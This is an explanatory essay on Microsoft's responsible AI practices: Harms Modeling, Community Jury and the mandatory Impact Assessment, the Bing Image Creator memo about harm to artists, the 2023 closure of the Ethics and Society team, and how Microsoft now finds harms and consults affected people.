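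More information is public about consultations that outside organizations run for technology companies. BIT, a British consultancy, worked with Stanford University on a forum, sponsored by Meta, about principles for AI chatbots. BIT reported that such forums are feasible and produce recommendations that companies can act on, though it was assessing its own work. Microsoft joined a similar project on AI agents. Stanford University's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents* described an online forum planned for the fall of 2025 with representative samples of the public. Both projects dealt with a whole class of technology, whereas a Community Jury is meant to help a team decide about the product it is building. By May 2026, Microsoft's Azure overview page no longer included Community Jury.

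## The tools in product development, before and after the team was closed

Microsoft left product teams to decide what to do with a list of harms or a jury's proposals. Neither Harms Modeling nor Community Jury appears ever to have been mandatory, and there is no sign that either could delay a release. Microsoft did require an Impact Assessment, which covers much of the same material and outlasted the Ethics and Society team.

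### From a listed harm to a design change

In its guide to Harms Modeling, Microsoft says the exercise should help a team anticipate harm, find gaps in the product that could put people at risk, and create ways to address them. Most of the guide is about anticipating harm, with almost nothing on addressing it. The exercise comes after the team has defined the product's purpose, uses and stakeholders, so it could take place before anyone writes code. Any business decision-makers who take part may be able to pay for a fix or move a deadline. But the instructions include no step for assigning each harm to someone, setting a date for fixing it or getting approval. The last column of Microsoft's sample form is for overall harm potential, so a team would probably have to record its mitigations somewhere else.

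A Community Jury's concerns reach the product team more directly, because the jurors and the team are in the same room. After the session, though, the team presumably has to weigh the jurors' proposals against every other feature and bug on its list.

The World Economic Forum also distinguished between rules and tools in its 2021 summary of its Microsoft case study. It described the Responsible AI Standard of the time as a set of steps that teams must follow, and Community Jury as one of several tools that help teams consider the consequences of their products. The Forum produced the full study, *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. In describing the study, the center's *Designing Durable Values* mentions community juries as a method for "consultations", which suggests that the juries gave advice rather than approval.

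The Forum reported that employees in Microsoft's Cognition team, which worked on computer vision and augmented reality, set a responsible AI goal with their managers as part of their performance evaluations, and that Microsoft was extending this practice to other teams. Such a goal would have given engineers a reason to try Harms Modeling, which was voluntary. The Forum also credited Microsoft's overall approach with better products, such as Custom Neural Voice, a speech product with an emphasis on transparency. But its summary includes no example of a feature that changed because of a harm listed through Harms Modeling or a proposal from a Community Jury.

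### The Impact Assessment

The second version of the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft (2022) released publicly in June of that year, requires an Impact Assessment for every AI system. A team completes it early, usually while defining the product's vision and requirements, and reviewers must approve it before development starts. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, when adding an intended use, and before each new release stage.

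Community Jury appears in the Standard as an optional way to talk to demographic groups that might get worse service from a system. Microsoft also recommends talking to the groups at risk from systems that allocate jobs, loans or housing, but doesn't mention the technique there. Harms Modeling does not appear in the Standard. Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples from the public edition, so its employees may have seen more.

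| | Harms Modeling | Community Jury | Impact Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | After the team defines purpose, uses and stakeholders | Not specified | Before development, with regular updates |
| Participants | Ideally a mixed product team | Jurors and the product team | The product team, then reviewers |
| Route to a design change | Ratings help the team set priorities | Jurors and the team work out solutions | The team enters a mitigation beside each harm |
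| Approval | None | None | Required before development |
| Status in the 2022 Standard | Not named in the public edition | Optional | Mandatory |

The Impact Assessment resembles Harms Modeling in content. Using the template from Microsoft (2022), a team lists the stakeholders for each intended use and the possible benefits and harms for each stakeholder, then considers failures and misuse. The team must also report a system to the Office of Responsible AI if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. These triggers correspond closely to three of the four categories in Harms Modeling but omit the fourth, the erosion of social and democratic structures.

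The overlap suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that one form was based on the other. Microsoft describes the template as the product of "a multi-year effort" and does not credit Harms Modeling in the template. Both forms could have drawn on the same colleagues or on Value Sensitive Design.

The main difference is how a team deals with the harms it has listed. With the Impact Assessment template, the team has to gather all the harms in a second table and plan a mitigation for each, but the template has no ratings for severity or probability. The accompanying guide (Microsoft, 2022) has prompts for matching a harm to one of the Standard's goals, each of which comes with requirements. If no goal fits, the team has to devise its own mitigation.

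The résumé screener from the earlier examples would go to the Office of Responsible AI because it affects access to employment. Suppose its team lists as a harm that rejected applicants get no explanation. This matches the intelligibility goal, which applies when a system informs decisions about people. The team must design the screener so that recruiters and applicants can understand its results. It must also choose a way to test whether they do, set criteria for release, and run the test. Microsoft's guide describes a similar system, which predicts college admissions and tells users what could have led to an approval, such as a higher grade average.

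Other goals would cover the screener's errors. Wrongful rejections are predictable, so the team must design the screener to avoid them where possible and otherwise build a fallback, such as having a recruiter read some of the rejected résumés. Because the screener allocates jobs, the team must also set a target for the largest acceptable difference in selection rates between demographic groups.

Reviewers who withhold approval can therefore stop a project before development begins. The Standard is more lenient later. If a system misses its release criteria for intelligibility or human oversight, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. Microsoft does not say that the release has to wait. The minimum sign-off only requires a manager to check that the form is complete, and any further approvals depend on the rules of each organization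 within the company.

A team can also complete the whole form without meeting anyone the system affects. Microsoft accepts conversations with stakeholders, focus groups and surveys as evidence that a system suits its purpose, but it also accepts experiments and usage data.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022, the Ethics and Society team foresaw in some detail how Bing Image Creator could harm artists, but employees said the team could not get two of its main remedies adopted. The product used OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written prompts. Platformer reported that, in testing, a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work.

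The team warned in a memo that this could hurt artists and lead to complaints against Microsoft. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they created, and doubted that many artists had agreed to let their work be used as training data. Its proposals included blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name.

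Employees said Microsoft adopted neither proposal before launching the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had prompted more work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts may be true, since other mitigations had also been proposed and Microsoft's reply, as reported by Platformer, did not specify the changes.

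The memo reads like the work of people who had to persuade. It acknowledged the damage to artists, but also argued that the problem needed redress "before it damages Microsoft's brand". A team that could delay the launch would have had less need to appeal to the company's reputation.

Platformer does not say whether the team used Harms Modeling, but the problem would have fitted easily into a harm description statement: if someone used the image generator to imitate a living artist, then the artist could lose commissions. An Impact Assessment might not have forced a solution either, because none of the Standard's goals deals specifically with products that compete with the people whose work helped train them. The product group would probably have had to choose its own mitigation.

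### The closure

The team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganization in October 2022, the month Bing Image Creator launched. Microsoft transferred most of the team's members to other parts of the company. In a meeting recording that Platformer heard, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, attributed the transfers to pressure from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed".

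One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, citing the company's negative effects on society. He said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same. In response to questions, he said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving into the product teams and the central group giving up some of its responsibilities. On March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team. This was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

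Microsoft told Platformer that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. That arrangement is defensible because someone inside a product team knows the code and the schedule and can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. Seven people in a central team could hardly have followed every product that used OpenAI's models.

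Current and former employees replied that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to connect its principles to product design. One said the closure left a gap in the overall design of AI products and put both the business and people at risk. Members of the team also said that Microsoft's leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as they tried to ship AI tools before their rivals.

Montgomery gave speed as the reason for moving people, which weakens Microsoft's case. An ethics specialist who reports to the manager responsible for a launch is also in a weak position to ask for a delay, though the central team apparently had no power to impose one either. The clearest loss was probably a group whose job included maintaining the tools and helping colleagues use them.

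### The Azure pages and outside adaptations

The toolkit stayed online for at least a year and a half after the closure. In October 2024, Microsoft's overview page still presented Judgment Call, Harms Modeling and Community Jury under the heading of responsible innovation. By July 2025, Microsoft had rewritten the page around "responsible engineering" and removed Judgment Call and Community Jury. It kept Harms Modeling but added "informal" to the description. The new page also directed readers to documents about the capabilities and limitations of Microsoft's own technologies.

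By May 2026, Microsoft had changed little else on the page apart from a product name and some advice on measuring an application's carbon emissions. Its contents list for Azure architecture in April 2026 included the Harms Modeling page, under the title "Understand potential harms", but not the Community Jury page. The Community Jury page may still exist at its old address, but readers would not find it by browsing the contents.

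*List of Harms*, which comes from outside Microsoft, adapts the company's list for machine learning and groups the entries by the moral value at stake, such as fairness, privacy or autonomy. It also separates each harm from the hazard that causes it. For example, when someone cannot get compensation for a bad decision, the hazard is that the system has no mechanism for recourse. This helps with the step Microsoft left vague, because a developer who knows the hazard has a better idea of what to build.

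C2PA, a coalition developing a technical standard for recording where digital content came from, also does what it calls harms modelling. C2PA combines knowledge of a system's design with evidence of how similar systems have affected different social groups, so its assessments depend less on imagination. Like Microsoft, it considers unintended uses and people who don't use the system, but this doesn't establish that it adapted Microsoft's method.

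### Microsoft's current practice

Microsoft now appears to look for harms mainly through its governance process, security work and product testing. In *Responsible AI*, an article about its internal AI projects, Microsoft says the Office of Responsible AI works closely with product and engineering teams and ensures that projects follow the Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an updated Standard with requirements for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The report also includes a case study of newer image generators, for which Microsoft combines safeguards in training, testing, filtering and monitoring.

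Microsoft recommends that developers who use language models on Azure identify potential harms, measure how the system performs on each one, and reduce them with four layers of mitigation. Measurement is a clear advance on Harms Modeling because a team can run the same tests before and after a fix to see whether the harm has become less common.

Security engineers have also taken on part of the work. Harms Modeling borrowed from threat modeling, and Microsoft's current advice on threat modeling for AI counts users' safety and trust among the assets to protect. Microsoft also urges teams to decide early what a system should never do, whatever the benefits. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduces another list for use in threat modeling, with suggested mitigations for each category of harm. Engineers can consult the list while designing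 an agent, and security staff can use it to test the agent before launch.

Product designers have a separate list, Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, which includes biased, unsafe and inaccurate output, as well as users' overreliance on AI. Testers can look for many of these problems in a system's answers. They would have more trouble detecting artists' loss of income, which can happen even when an image generator does what its users want.

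There is less evidence that Microsoft consults the people its products affect. In the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Natasha Crampton names collaborations with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and with AI safety and security institutes, and contributions to MLCommons benchmarks. These partners can help Microsoft evaluate its systems, but they do not represent the job applicants or artists a system might harm.

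The 2022 Standard recommended working with members of affected groups but did not require it. Microsoft has shown some continuing interest in consultation by joining Stanford's forum on AI agents. But a product team that wants to examine its design with rejected job applicants, for example, apparently still has to organize the session on its own initiative.
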